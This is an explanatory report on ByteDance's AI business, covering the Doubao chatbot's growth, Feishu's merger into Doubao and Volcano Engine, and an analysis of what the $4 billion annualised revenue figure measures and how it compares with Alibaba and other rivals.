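# ByteDance's $4 billion AI business and the merger of Feishu (Lark) into Doubao

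## What are Doubao, Feishu and Volcano Engine, and where did they come from?

ByteDance is a Chinese technology company, best known abroad for owning the video app TikTok. On 30 July 2026 it broke up Feishu, its workplace app for chat, documents, meetings and calendars, called Lark outside China. Feishu's product team joined the team that makes Doubao, ByteDance's AI chatbot, and its marketing, sales and customer-service staff joined Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud-computing unit, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Reshuffles Feishu* (2026). ByteDance also disclosed that its language models were bringing in revenue at a rate of $4 billion a year, more than any other Chinese firm had publicly claimed, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance quietly makes $4bn a year from AI* (2026).

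That $4 billion is annualised revenue, often shortened to ARR, which a company calculates by taking its revenue over a short recent period and scaling it up to a year. A firm that took in $10 million in one month would report annualised revenue of $120 million, even if it had earned almost nothing in the previous eleven months. The figure measures the current pace of revenue and is a poor guide to what the firm earned over the past year or will earn over the next. Chinese reports on Feishu instead use ARR to mean annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of a firm's active subscriptions.

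ByteDance's staff have used Feishu since 2017. The company opened Volcano Engine in 2021 and released Doubao in 2023. Doubao is now the name of both the public chatbot app and the family of language models behind it and much else at ByteDance.

### The Doubao app

ByteDance came late to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from huge quantities of it. Its chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff in January 2024 that the company had only begun to discuss GPT, OpenAI's family of models, in 2023. Pandaily's *ByteDance Gathers Multiple Executives to Increase AI R&D* (2024), which draws on the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, has the fullest account of how the work began. ByteDance put together its first large-model team in January 2023. The search department led the work on language, with around a dozen people, and another group worked on images. Zhu Wenjia, who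 had been in charge of TikTok's technology in Singapore, returned to China to lead the effort.

Doubao's project code name was Grace, as a ByteDance spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *TikTok-Owner Tests ChatGPT-Style Bot After Joining China AI Race* (2023). Employees were testing the chatbot by June 2023. Feng reported in *TikTok owner ByteDance is testing ChatGPT-like chatbot* that ByteDance had built it within Feishu, the office app whose product team Doubao took in three years later. One tester told Bloomberg that a pop-up message described the bot as running on several language models. The public version ran on ByteDance's own model, Skylark (Yunque in Chinese).

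The open test of that version started on 17 August 2023, according to 中国电子报 (2023), an electronics industry trade newspaper. *TikTok Parent Company ByteDance Releases Generative AI Chatbot Dou Bao in China* (2023), published a day later, describes an Android app and a website open to anyone without an invitation code, with an iPhone version still in development. By then Grace had become Doubao, a name that aiproem translates as "Bean-Paste Bun" in *ByteDance's AI Legacy and Strategy*.

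Flow, the ByteDance division for AI apps that now houses Doubao, is newer than the app, at least under that name. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported in late November 2023 that ByteDance had set up the division. According to *ByteDance has established a new AI department called Flow* (ChainCatcher, 2023), Flow's recruitment post described it as an AI innovation business team and listed two chatbots as already launched, Doubao in China and Cici overseas. 中国电子报 asked ByteDance to confirm the story but had no answer by press time. Flow was probably a new structure for people who were already at work, plus recruits from elsewhere in the company. *China's ByteDance Sets Up New Division Focusing on AI Applications* (Liao and Zhu, 2023) mentions key staff who moved over from Feishu and from Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok.

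Accounts differ on who led Flow. Liao and Zhu, following 36Kr, put Zhu Wenjia in charge, with Hong Dingkun, a ByteDance vice president, responsible for technology. By February 2024, TMTPost's *ByteDance Suggests Chinese Sora Rival Boximator is Too Premature to Use* had identified Zhu Jun, a former TikTok executive who had earlier founded the video app Musical.ly, as Flow's head of product. TAIBO's *ByteFlow team adjustment* (2025) dates Zhu Jun's responsibility for Flow to March 2023, about eight months before anyone reported that Flow existed.

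These versions can be reconciled. Zhu Jun may well have started working on AI products in the spring of 2023 and kept them when they became a division, while Zhu Wenjia worked mainly on the models. Their roles were divided this way by 2025, when Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development* described Zhu Jun as the head of Flow and Zhu Wenjia as joint head of Seed, the division that develops ByteDance's models.

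Pandaily reported that ByteDance set up a new team for AI applications in Shanghai at the end of 2023. It mentioned the team alongside a project, under the head of Douyin and the head of commercial product technology, to combine AI with Douyin and ByteDance's commercial products, but did not say who led the Shanghai team. Doubao had been public for about four months by then, so this team cannot have created it, and Shanghai is probably not where Doubao began. The phrase "AI innovation" comes from Flow's job advertisement, so an account that credits Doubao to an AI innovation unit in Shanghai would confuse that team with Flow.

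Flow was small at first, with around 50 people working on Doubao and Cici in early 2024, and insiders told Tech Planet that it was short of staff. Qi Junyuan, a vice president for Feishu's products, transferred in and by September 2025 was running the desktop version of Doubao. That month, TAIBO reported, Zhao Qi took over all of Doubao. He had run ByteDance's growth operations and then worked in human resources. Well before the merger, Tong Yao, a Feishu product manager, began reporting to Zhao as a second boss so that Doubao and Feishu's office tools would work together more closely.

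### How many people use Doubao

The app is free, and since 24 June 2026 ByteDance has also offered a paid professional version. Most counts of its users come from QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that measures app use. The usual measure is monthly active users, the number of people who open the app at least once in a month. The table lists earlier figures alongside three from 2026, for March (DoNews' *豆包的下一步是拆分吗？*, 2026), June, and September (凤凰网's *红果免费短剧用户量达4.3亿，超越豆包成抖音集团第二大应用*, 2026). The December 2025 figure comes from Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026).

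| Period | Monthly users | Who counted | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | 2 million | Tech Planet's unnamed sources | Pandaily |
| January 2024 | 4 million | Tech Planet's unnamed sources | Pandaily |
| First quarter of 2025 | 110 million | QuestMobile | aiproem |
| December 2025 | 227 million | Counter not named | Caixin |
| March 2026 | 345 million | QuestMobile | DoNews |
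| June 2026 | 382 million | QuestMobile | Caixin |
| September 2026 | 419 million | QuestMobile, app plus mini programs | 凤凰网 |

If the December figure is comparable with the later ones, Doubao gained 118 million monthly users in the three months around the Lunar New Year and 37 million in the next three months. Chinese technology companies spend most heavily to win users during the holiday. ByteDance paid 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) for an exclusive partnership with the Spring Festival Gala, the television show that much of the country watches on Lunar New Year's Eve, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 4.5 billion yuan on cash subsidies for their own AI apps.

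By June, Doubao had more monthly users than its three nearest rivals combined. QuestMobile's chart in Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026) shows Alibaba's Qwen app with 167 million, DeepSeek with 130 million and Tencent's Yuanbao with about 50 million. Doubao was the sixteenth most used app of any kind in China, according to 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026).

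The September number includes people who reach Doubao through mini programs, the lightweight apps that run inside larger ones such as WeChat, so part of the rise from 382 million may come from the wider definition of a user. QuestMobile also found that the average user opened Doubao 72 times in September for a total of 132.5 minutes, or only a little over four minutes a day. Time per user had fallen 7.8% since the previous quarter, while DeepSeek's had risen 9.5%.

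Daily figures are less certain. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025), from late December, cites people familiar with ByteDance's internal data who put daily users above 100 million. That is consistent with the monthly figure in the table and with the 155 million weekly users that QuestMobile reported in the same month, according to The News' *China's ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for agent era*. Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026) reported that a private survey also found more than 100 million daily users during the February holiday. 赵's *字节AI业务大调整* (2026), a report for the Phoenix news site, puts daily users above 200 million after the Spring Festival, without saying who counted them. That number is possible for an app with 345 million monthly users in March, but it is less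 well supported than the QuestMobile counts.

### Feishu

Feishu's first users were ByteDance employees, who all moved to it in 2017. A global version followed in 2019. Liang Rubo recounted this history at Feishu's annual conference on 15 September 2026, according to *字节AI办公大重组*, a report by 董 (2026) for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. He said ByteDance had spent more than two years polishing Feishu before releasing it, longer than it had held back any other product in his time at the company.

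Feishu combines tools that many companies buy separately: group chat, shared documents and spreadsheets, a calendar, video meetings, file storage, and forms for approving things like expenses. Among American products, journalists most often compare it with Slack, though Slack is mainly a chat tool. ByteDance sells Feishu to businesses as software-as-a-service (SaaS), which means that customers pay a subscription to use it over the internet while ByteDance runs and updates it. Its subscriptions were worth more than 3 billion yuan a year (about $430 million) in 2025, according to the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, which 赵 cites.

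This kind of software is hard to replace once a company relies on it, because it holds the company's files, conversations and procedures. It is also a natural place to put an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using software tools, unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers. In the version of Feishu that ByteDance presented in September 2026, users can add an agent to a group chat much as they would a colleague, and have it write a document, fill in a table, arrange a meeting or start an approval.

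OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can download and run, suddenly became popular in early 2026, and Feishu was the only Chinese messaging platform it supported. Citing an employee at another Chinese messaging company, Caixin reported in March that OpenClaw's support had driven a surge in Feishu's user base and put pressure on Alibaba's and Tencent's rival platforms. It gave no figure for the surge.

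In 2021, ByteDance divided itself into six business units: Douyin, TikTok, Feishu, Volcano Engine, the education business Dali and the games business Nuverse. The head of each reported directly to Liang. Feishu remained one of the six until the break-up.

### Volcano Engine

ByteDance launched Volcano Engine in 2021 to sell other companies the kind of technology it developed for its own apps, such as the recommendation software that picks the next video on TikTok, along with data analysis and computing power for rent. Its customers include online retailers, carmakers and entertainment companies. Tan Dai, who runs Volcano Engine, previously worked on basic infrastructure at Baidu, the Chinese search company, according to 凤凰网's *字节三个男人，盘出两张豆包脸* (2026).

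The AI part of the business took shape in June 2023, two months before Doubao came out, when Volcano Engine opened a platform called Volcano Ark. Companies could use it to compare several language models and pick those that suited them. 中国电子报 likened the business to selling shovels in a gold rush, which does well whoever finds the gold. The industry calls this kind of business model-as-a-service (MaaS). The seller runs the model on its own computers, and customers send it requests from their software over the internet and pay for what they use. A retailer might use a Doubao model this way for its customer-service chat, or a carmaker for its dashboard voice assistant.

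Customers usually pay by the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. Sellers commonly charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. In the summer of 2025, a fast, cheap Doubao model cost 0.15 yuan per million input tokens and 1.5 yuan per million output tokens (Zhang, 2025, *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Supercharges AI Offerings With Major Model Upgrades*). At those prices, summarizing a 10,000-token document in 1,000 tokens costs 0.0015 yuan for the input and 0.0015 yuan for the output, a total of 0.003 yuan, or about a twenty-fifth of one US cent.

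At such prices the business depends on volume, which grew about a thousandfold in under two years. In May 2025 the Doubao models were handling 16.4 trillion tokens a day, 137 times as many as at their launch a year earlier, which implies a starting point of roughly 120 billion. TechNode put the daily total above 50 trillion by December 2025, and in April 2026 Volcano Engine announced that it had passed 120 trillion (Cheng, 2026, *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*). Revenue may not have grown as fast, because prices were falling at the same time.

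Volcano Engine, including the parts unrelated to language models, took in more than 12 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion) in 2024 and was aiming for more than 25 billion in 2025. Zhang also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Doubao had 46.4% of China's market for large models on public clouds, more than Baidu's and Alibaba's cloud units combined.

### Seed

The Doubao app, Feishu and Volcano Engine all depend on the models that Seed develops. ByteDance created Seed in early 2023 to bring together its research on language, images and speech, with staff in Beijing, Singapore and Palo Alto. In May 2024, ByteDance replaced Skylark, the model behind the first public version of the chatbot, with a family of models named Doubao. It also has an image model called Seedream and a video model called Seedance. In the early days, ByteDance's AI apps for overseas users ran on other companies'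 models, as Pandaily noted in 2024.

Wu Yonghui has led Seed's basic research since February 2025, when he joined after 17 years at Google, where he most recently worked on its Gemini models. By July 2026, according to 赵, Seed had more than 2,000 employees, including researchers, engineers, data labellers and translators, and Wu reported directly to Liang. Seed and Flow are both top-level departments, as is Douyin. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) reports that in August ByteDance added a department alongside them to find, clean and check the models' training data and handle AI safety.

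At the September conference, Liang said ByteDance now intends Doubao to supply the agents, Volcano Engine to supply the models, computing power and services for businesses, and Feishu to be the place where people do their work. For example, an employee might use Doubao Work, the office agent ByteDance launched on 25 August 2026, which can draw on the documents and conversations the employer keeps in Feishu. An employer that wants its own agent can build one with Volcano Engine's models and tools and connect it to Feishu too.

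## What does the $4 billion figure measure?

ByteDance calculated the $4 billion figure by annualising its AI model customers' average consumption in July 2026. It did not say which products it counted, but reports on Volcano Engine from the preceding months allow a reasonable guess.

### Where the number came from

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the figure on 30 July alongside an internal memo about the reorganisation. The memo may not have mentioned the figure, because The Next Web's summary of the story attributes the plan for Feishu to the memo but the $4 billion only to the newspaper.

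Two mainland outlets carried the figure the same morning. 财新's *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026), published on Caixin's Chinese-language site at 10:48, attributes it to ByteDance. The newspaper National Business Daily followed forty minutes later without naming a source, using a stock phrase that means "it is understood". The two reports otherwise give the figure in almost the same words. Both specify average consumption in July, refer to ByteDance's "large-model business", and add that its annualised revenue exceeds that of all other Chinese model companies combined. Two reporters are unlikely to have arrived at such similar wording independently, so ByteDance probably supplied it to the press.

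Caixin Global (2026) reports that ByteDance "disclosed" the figure, which is fair if the word is not taken to mean a financial filing. ByteDance is not listed on a stock exchange. It made the number known through journalists, without accounts to support it, so outsiders cannot check it.

### From one month to a year

"Consumption" most likely means the value of what customers used in July, not the money they paid in. This matters because some ByteDance customers pay far ahead. Makers of short dramas have put as much as 50 million yuan ($7.4 million) into their Volcano Engine accounts in a single payment, according to Cheng in *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, a feature translated from 36Kr. If ByteDance had annualised July's receipts, it would have multiplied payments meant to last for months by twelve. Annualising consumption avoids that. It is unclear whether ByteDance valued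 the consumption at list prices or at what customers paid after discounts.

An annual figure of $4 billion works out to about $333 million a month, or $11 million a day. At the July exchange rate of roughly 6.8 yuan to the dollar, it is 27.2 billion yuan a year and nearly 2.3 billion a month. The number came out on 30 July, so the average can cover only part of July.

The $4 billion figure is an annualised run rate, as Li (2026) correctly calls it in *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate*. Some headlines describe it inaccurately. The Next Web's has ByteDance making $4 billion a year, which sounds like money already earned, and others call the revenue "projected", which sounds like a forecast.

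The run rate is far higher than the revenue actually earned because the business was tiny until recently. Volcano Engine took in only about 1.5 billion yuan ($221 million) from model-as-a-service in all of 2025, according to Cheng in *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine’s MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth*. If this is roughly the same business as the one behind the $4 billion, and no earlier month was better than July, then revenue from August 2025 to July 2026 was at most 17.4 billion yuan (under $2.6 billion). That total counts all 1.5 billion yuan from 2025 as if it came in the last five months of the year, and adds seven months at July's pace. The true total was probably much lower, since the product that drove the growth only came out in February.

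In April, Volcano Engine raised its model-as-a-service target for 2026 to 15 billion yuan, from 10 billion at the end of 2025. Six months at July's pace would bring in 13.6 billion, so Volcano Engine would have needed only 1.4 billion from the first half of the year to reach the target. It almost certainly made more than that. Either it was on course to beat the target comfortably, or the $4 billion covers more than model-as-a-service. It is quite possible that Volcano Engine was on course to beat the target, since it had been raising it almost every month. Its head, Tan Dai, also told 36Kr in June that for three years running he had set a goal his team thought impossible and found it nearly met by the middle of the year.

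A single month is also a short base for an annual figure like ByteDance's. Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, wrote in November that by industry custom a month is the shortest reasonable period to annualise, and a quarter is steadier. It was writing about Tencent, which had annualised seven days of sales of its office agent.

### Seedance

Most of the $4 billion must come from Volcano Engine's sales of access to models. The video model, Seedance, probably earns more than any other. Tan told 36Kr that it had brought in more than half of Volcano Engine's model-as-a-service revenue so far in 2026.

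Few customers paid for Seedance before 2026. Studios preferred Kling, a video model from ByteDance's rival Kuaishou, and one customer told 36Kr that his company had used Seedance only a few hundred times in a year. Seedance 2.0 came out on 10 February, just before the Lunar New Year, and demand was so heavy that some people waited up to ten hours for a clip of 12 to 15 seconds. The first revenue came from users who paid to skip the queue.

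In April, Volcano Engine opened Seedance 2.0 to all businesses, but reserved the full version for those that signed an annual contract worth at least 10 million yuan ($1.5 million). The full version can handle many requests at once and use the licensed likenesses of real people. Content companies that make videos in bulk need both features. Some smaller firms tried to pool their orders to reach the minimum.

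The main buyers make short dramas, which are series of brief episodes that people watch on their phones. One distributor roughly estimates that a drama of about 100 minutes costs 500,000 to 1 million yuan to film with actors and 50,000 to 100,000 yuan to make with AI. Seedance 2.0 costs about 1 yuan per second of 720p video, nearly double the price of comparable Chinese models. At that price, 100 minutes of footage costs about 6,000 yuan, so a studio can throw away several takes of every shot and still save most of the cost of filming with actors.

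By early June, unnamed sources at several large technology companies had told 36Kr that Seedance 2.0 earned Volcano Engine more than 1 billion yuan a month. At 1 yuan a second, 1 billion yuan would pay for nearly 32 years of video every month. It equals about 44% of the 2.3 billion yuan a month implied by the $4 billion figure.

According to 凤凰网科技's *AI从业者：字节Seedance2.0毛利率或达90%* (2026), Tan told reporters in June, without giving a figure of his own, that the Seedance revenue figures circulating online were all too high, and that short dramas were only a very small part of its use, alongside manufacturing, retail, education and the training of self-driving cars. His denial is hard to reconcile with his other statement unless Seedance's sales kept growing into the summer. If the whole $4 billion is model-as-a-service revenue and Seedance's share in July was still above half, Seedance earned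 over 1.1 billion yuan that month. Tan may have been objecting to figures higher than 1 billion, or 1 billion may have been too high in May and about right by July. The $4 billion may also include other kinds of revenue, which would make Seedance's part of it smaller.

His remark about short dramas is less convincing as a description of where the money comes from. In *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔*, 王 counts the short-drama industry among Seedance's most important sources of revenue, and nearly all the customers 36Kr found paying tens of millions of yuan were in that industry. A carmaker or a school may well use Seedance, but probably for far fewer minutes of video.

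### How much comes from consumers

ByteDance has not said how much of the $4 billion comes from businesses and how much from consumers. *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site 虎嗅 two days after the announcement, estimates that about nine tenths comes from businesses. Its author inferred this from public clues. The Doubao app had over 200 million daily users in the first half of 2026 but took in less than 1 million yuan a day. The evidence for business revenue was Volcano Engine's large share of the cloud market, its revenue target and the reported sales of Seedance. The nine tenths was not calculated from these figures, so it is best read as "nearly all".

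The Chinese outlet LatePost reported the Doubao app's figure of a million yuan a day, and 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) adds that most of it was commission on shopping. That is 365 million yuan a year, or 1.3% of the $4 billion. But the first half of the year ended less than a week after Doubao's paid version appeared on 24 June, and July was the first full month of subscriptions. To supply a tenth of July's revenue, Doubao would have needed about 3.3 million subscribers on its cheapest plan, at 68 yuan a month. That is conceivable, since it is under 1% of Doubao's monthly users, but it would be a very fast start for an app that people were used to getting free.

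The commentary leaves out Dreamina, ByteDance's app for making images and videos, which also charges its users. A strategy employee at a large company estimated for 36Kr that Dreamina earned 210 to 220 million yuan in April, nearly all of it from Seedance 2.0. This is one outsider's guess, but at that rate Dreamina alone would account for about 9% of the $4 billion. If ByteDance counted it, consumers may have supplied somewhat more than a tenth of the total in July. Some of Dreamina's paying users are surely professionals, which makes the consumer share even less certain.

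### What else might be in it

A figure based on consumption could easily include what ByteDance's own apps pay Volcano Engine. CapCut, its video editor, and Hongguo, its short-drama app, both use Seedance, and according to Cheng they get no discount. That suggests Volcano Engine charges them as it would an outside customer. The money never leaves ByteDance, so an auditor would exclude it from the group's revenue. If the $4 billion includes this money, it overstates what ByteDance earns from outside customers, and nobody has reported by how much.

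EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*, from November 2026, also puts ByteDance at $4 billion but says the figure covers cloud computing and related businesses. That conflicts with the label "large-model business", and the article gives no source for its estimate. The broader definition also doesn't fit Volcano Engine's revenue target. Volcano Engine was aiming for more than 25 billion yuan from all its business in 2025, of which models brought in only about 1.5 billion. If it came close to that goal, the rest of its business plus a year of Seedance at 1 billion yuan a month would come to about 35 billion yuan, well above the 27.2 billion yuan that $4 billion is worth. The $4 billion therefore cannot include the whole cloud business, though it may include some computing power that customers rent to run AI.

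Feishu's subscriptions, worth over 3 billion yuan a year in 2025, would make up about 11% of the $4 billion if ByteDance had counted them. It probably did not, since most of that money pays for chat, documents and meetings. It is less clear whether ByteDance counted sales of Feishu's AI products. National Business Daily reported that more than nine in ten of Feishu's new customers in the second quarter of 2026 also bought these products, and ByteDance could reasonably count those sales as part of its large-model business.

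Sales abroad were probably small in the spring. As 王 points out, Seedance's monthly revenue passed 1 billion yuan before Volcano Engine had fully opened it to overseas software developers, so most of the money came from China and parts of Asia. It is unknown whether that had changed by July, or whether ByteDance counts revenue from its overseas AI apps.

### Revenue per token

Volcano Engine publishes daily token counts for the Doubao models much more readily than revenue. *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (李, 2026) reports that the count rose from 120 billion in May 2024 to 180 trillion in June 2026, a 1,500-fold increase. In April, TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) reported that Tan credited the most recent growth to AI video and agents. An agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot because every step of a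 task adds to the count.

In June Tan also said that growth showed no sign of slowing, as reported in 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). He was right in absolute terms, since the daily count rose by about 60 trillion in both the three months to March and the three months to June. But percentage growth halved, from 100% to 50%.

Dividing $11 million a day by 180 trillion tokens gives about 6 US cents, or 0.41 yuan, per million tokens, which is far below ByteDance's own prices. Its main model of June 2026, Doubao 2.1 Pro, costs 6 yuan per million input tokens, 30 yuan per million output tokens, and 1.2 yuan per million for input that the system has recently processed and stored. In coding and agent work, where much of the input repeats, the average is 1.96 yuan per million, according to 张 in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*. That is still nearly five times the 0.41 yuan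 that ByteDance earned across all its tokens.

The main reason is that most of the tokens probably earn nothing from outside customers. Tan has said that the 180 trillion includes use inside ByteDance and by the Doubao app, most of whose users pay nothing. Figures for 2025 give a rough upper limit on the paid share. Customers of China's public clouds used 1,944 trillion tokens that year, and Volcano Engine supplied 49.5% of them, or about 960 trillion. Doubao's total was already 16.4 trillion a day in May 2025 and growing, so the models must have handled at least 3,500 trillion from June to December. Even if all of Volcano Engine's cloud sales had fallen in those seven months, they would have made up at most about 27% of the tokens.

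If the paid share were still about a quarter in the summer of 2026, ByteDance would have been earning about 24 cents, or 1.7 yuan, per million paid tokens, which is a believable price. But the paid share may have risen by then. In June a person close to Volcano Engine told 36Kr that its daily tokens were growing by nearly 40% a month, whereas the rise from 120 trillion in March to 180 trillion in June is only 14% a month. Both can be true if the faster rate applies to Volcano Engine's customers and the slower one to all use of the Doubao models. The number of companies that had used more than a trillion tokens also rose, from 100 at the end of 2025 to over 200 in June.

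Video, by contrast, raises the average, because Volcano Engine also bills Seedance by the token, at a price that can be dozens of times higher than for text. If Seedance brought in half of the $4 billion, all the other models together earned about 3 cents for every million tokens in the total. The revenue and token figures also come from different months. If tokens were still growing by 14% a month, the July count would have been about 205 trillion, and the average a little over 5 cents per million.

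虎嗅 calculated that 180 trillion tokens a day would be worth 33 to 66 billion yuan a year at the lowest prices outside customers pay, compared with the 27.2 billion ByteDance reported. Since a large part of that 27.2 billion comes from video, ByteDance must be giving away most of its text tokens or using them itself. The token count is therefore a poor guide to revenue. A busy day on the free Doubao app adds trillions of tokens but hardly any revenue, and a studio that moves its production to Seedance may bring in millions of yuan while using few tokens.

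### Newer figures

ByteDance does not seem to have updated either total as of early December 2026. EconoTimes still used the $4 billion figure in November, more than three months after the announcement, and June's 180 trillion appears to be the latest daily count for the Doubao models.

On 18 November, ByteDance gave a newer figure for part of the business, announcing that business customers of Doubao Work, its office agent, were worth more than 2 billion yuan (about $290 million) a year. Yicai reported this as annual recurring revenue and noted that Feishu's existing customers had helped to bring it in. Adding it to the $4 billion would be a mistake because the two figures measure different things, and because some of those customers may already have been paying for Feishu's AI features in July, which would put them in the $4 billion total.

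## How does ByteDance's AI revenue compare with that of its rivals?

In July 2026 ByteDance earned more from its AI models than any other Chinese company. It also claimed to earn more than all of them combined. That was consistent with the figures public at the time, but probably wrong given what its rivals actually earned that month. Alibaba's AI business is larger than ByteDance's if it includes the computing power Alibaba rents out. OpenAI and Anthropic each earn at least ten times as much as ByteDance.

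### The published figures

Chinese AI companies have no common definition of AI revenue, and only some of them publish accounts. Alibaba reports every quarter, while Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) and MiniMax, two listed model developers, report less often. Figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot (maker of the Kimi chatbot) come mostly from unnamed sources or outside estimates.

虎嗅 collected the figures that were public when ByteDance made its announcement, and two research groups compiled newer ones in the autumn. Rhodium Group, an American firm, published *Examining China's AI Financing* on 17 September. Its estimates appear in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) and 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The other study, *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, appears under 6 October on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page. Its company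 figures come from 张's summary, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

Alibaba has two rows in the table because it uses two measures. Figures for the wider measure come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) and, for the following quarter, from 程's *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (2026). Multiplying each quarterly figure by four gives the annual pace. The mid-year figure for Anthropic comes from China AI Map, an anonymous online tracker and the weakest of these sources.

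| Company | Mid-2026 | Latest | What it counts | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | $4 billion (July) | Nothing newer | "Large-model business" | 虎嗅 |
| Alibaba, models | $1.2 billion (May) | $2.4 billion (August) | Mainly access to models | 虎嗅, 凤凰网 |
| Alibaba, AI-related products | $7.3 billion (April–June) | $10.7 billion (July–September) | Models and, almost certainly, rented computing | Alibaba, 程 |
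| Zhipu | $1 billion (July) | $1.8 billion (September) | Model access and coding subscriptions | 虎嗅, China Money Network |
| DeepSeek | $0.4–0.5 billion (July) | $0.5–1 billion (September) | About nine-tenths model access | 虎嗅, China Money Network, 张 |
| Moonshot | Over $0.3 billion (June) | $1 billion (September) | Over seven-tenths model access | 虎嗅, 张 |
| MiniMax | No figure | $0.8 billion (September) | Not stated | 张 |
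| OpenAI | $25 billion | $40 billion (September) | Whole company | 虎嗅, 张 |
| Anthropic | $47 billion | $65 billion (September) | Whole company | China AI Map, 张 |

Zhipu's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to 凤凰网. The January figure is lower than the $106 million that Fortune (2026) reports for the whole of 2025, which is odd for a company growing this fast. The likely reason is that the annualised figures cover only model access and coding subscriptions. In 2025 Zhipu earned 73.7% of its revenue by installing models on the machines of government bodies, state firms and banks, and it has since cut back that work.

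Rhodium estimates DeepSeek's revenue at about $0.5 billion, while Epoch AI estimates about $1 billion. Rhodium calculated that DeepSeek's valuation was 163 times its annualised revenue. Using the $74 billion valuation reported by China Money Network, that implies revenue of $454 million, in line with what insiders told The Information in July. Epoch AI's higher figure may include some later growth, or it may reflect a different estimation method.

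Neither study includes Tencent or Baidu in its revenue total, although both companies sell access to models through their clouds. Rhodium's total of $10.7 billion covers seven companies, including Kuaishou, which owns the video model Kling. Subtracting the other six companies' revenue leaves $200–400 million for Kuaishou, depending on which figure for Zhipu is used.

### More than all the others combined?

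According to 虎嗅, ByteDance calculated internally that its AI revenue exceeded that of the other main Chinese model companies combined. Public figures for Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot totaled about 12 billion yuan a year, compared with ByteDance's 27.2 billion, so whether the claim holds depends mostly on Alibaba's revenue.

| Measure used for Alibaba | Alibaba (billion yuan) | Four rivals together (billion yuan) | Is ByteDance's 27.2 billion more? |
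| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave Alibaba out | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| Models and applications, May | 8 | 20 | Yes |
| Mainly model access, August | 16.3 | 28 | No, by a little |
| AI-related products, April–June | 49.5 | 61 | No |

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave the 8 billion figure on an earnings call in May, along with a target of 30 billion by the end of the year. 虎嗅 must be wrong that the 8 billion covers all of Alibaba Cloud's AI revenue, including computing power. Alibaba reported 12.4 billion yuan from AI-related products in the three months to June alone, so 8 billion for a whole year must cover something much narrower. It is probably the fairest match for ByteDance's "large-model business", and on that comparison ByteDance's claim holds by a margin of 7 billion yuan.

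But Alibaba's 8 billion yuan figure was two months older than the July figure ByteDance used for itself. If Rhodium's August estimate measures roughly the same business, Alibaba's model revenue doubled over the summer, and steady growth would have put it at about 13 billion yuan in July. For ByteDance's claim to hold, MiniMax, Kuaishou, Tencent, Baidu and whatever Moonshot had added since June could have totaled only 2 to 3 billion yuan ($300–400 million). MiniMax alone was at $800 million by September. The claim was therefore probably slightly wrong for July, though ByteDance could hardly have known its rivals' July sales when it made it.

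The claim looks weaker now in any case. By September, the other five companies were together earning $7 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's figures. ByteDance's AI revenue would need to have grown by three-quarters since July to match that, and the company has published nothing that indicates whether it did.

### Has Alibaba overtaken ByteDance?

On 19 November Alibaba reported that its AI-related products had brought in 17.9 billion yuan between July and September, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Wu told analysts on the earnings call that this business had passed $10 billion a year. Readers who compare that with ByteDance's $4 billion could easily conclude that Alibaba overtook its rival in the autumn.

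The two numbers measure different things, because Alibaba's almost certainly includes the rental of computing power. On the call, Wu attributed the cloud business's growth to computing, storage, model access and AI applications, and mentioned demand from AI labs for both training and running models. A lab that trains its own model has far more use for Alibaba's chips than for its models. Wu also said AI-related products made up 49% of the cloud unit's recurring revenue from outside customers. According to ITBear科技资讯's *阿里AI云与算力服务季度收入609.73亿元，同比增53%*, that recurring revenue comes mainly from pay-as-you-go and subscription cloud services and excludes sales of computing equipment. Alibaba's number therefore seems to include revenue from renting out chips but not from selling them.

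Rhodium estimated in August that Alibaba was earning $2.4 billion a year from model access, or about 4 billion yuan a quarter. That is less than 25% of the 17.9 billion. Even if Alibaba had already reached its year-end target of 30 billion yuan a year, model access would account for only about 42%. Most of the $10 billion must therefore come from something else, most likely rented computing.

Alibaba also reports a segment called AI Labs and Applications, which took in 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, according to 证券时报. The segment includes the research labs, the Qwen app and the office agent QwenWork. Alibaba sells model access through its cloud, so it is a coincidence that the segment's revenue is close to the estimate for model access.

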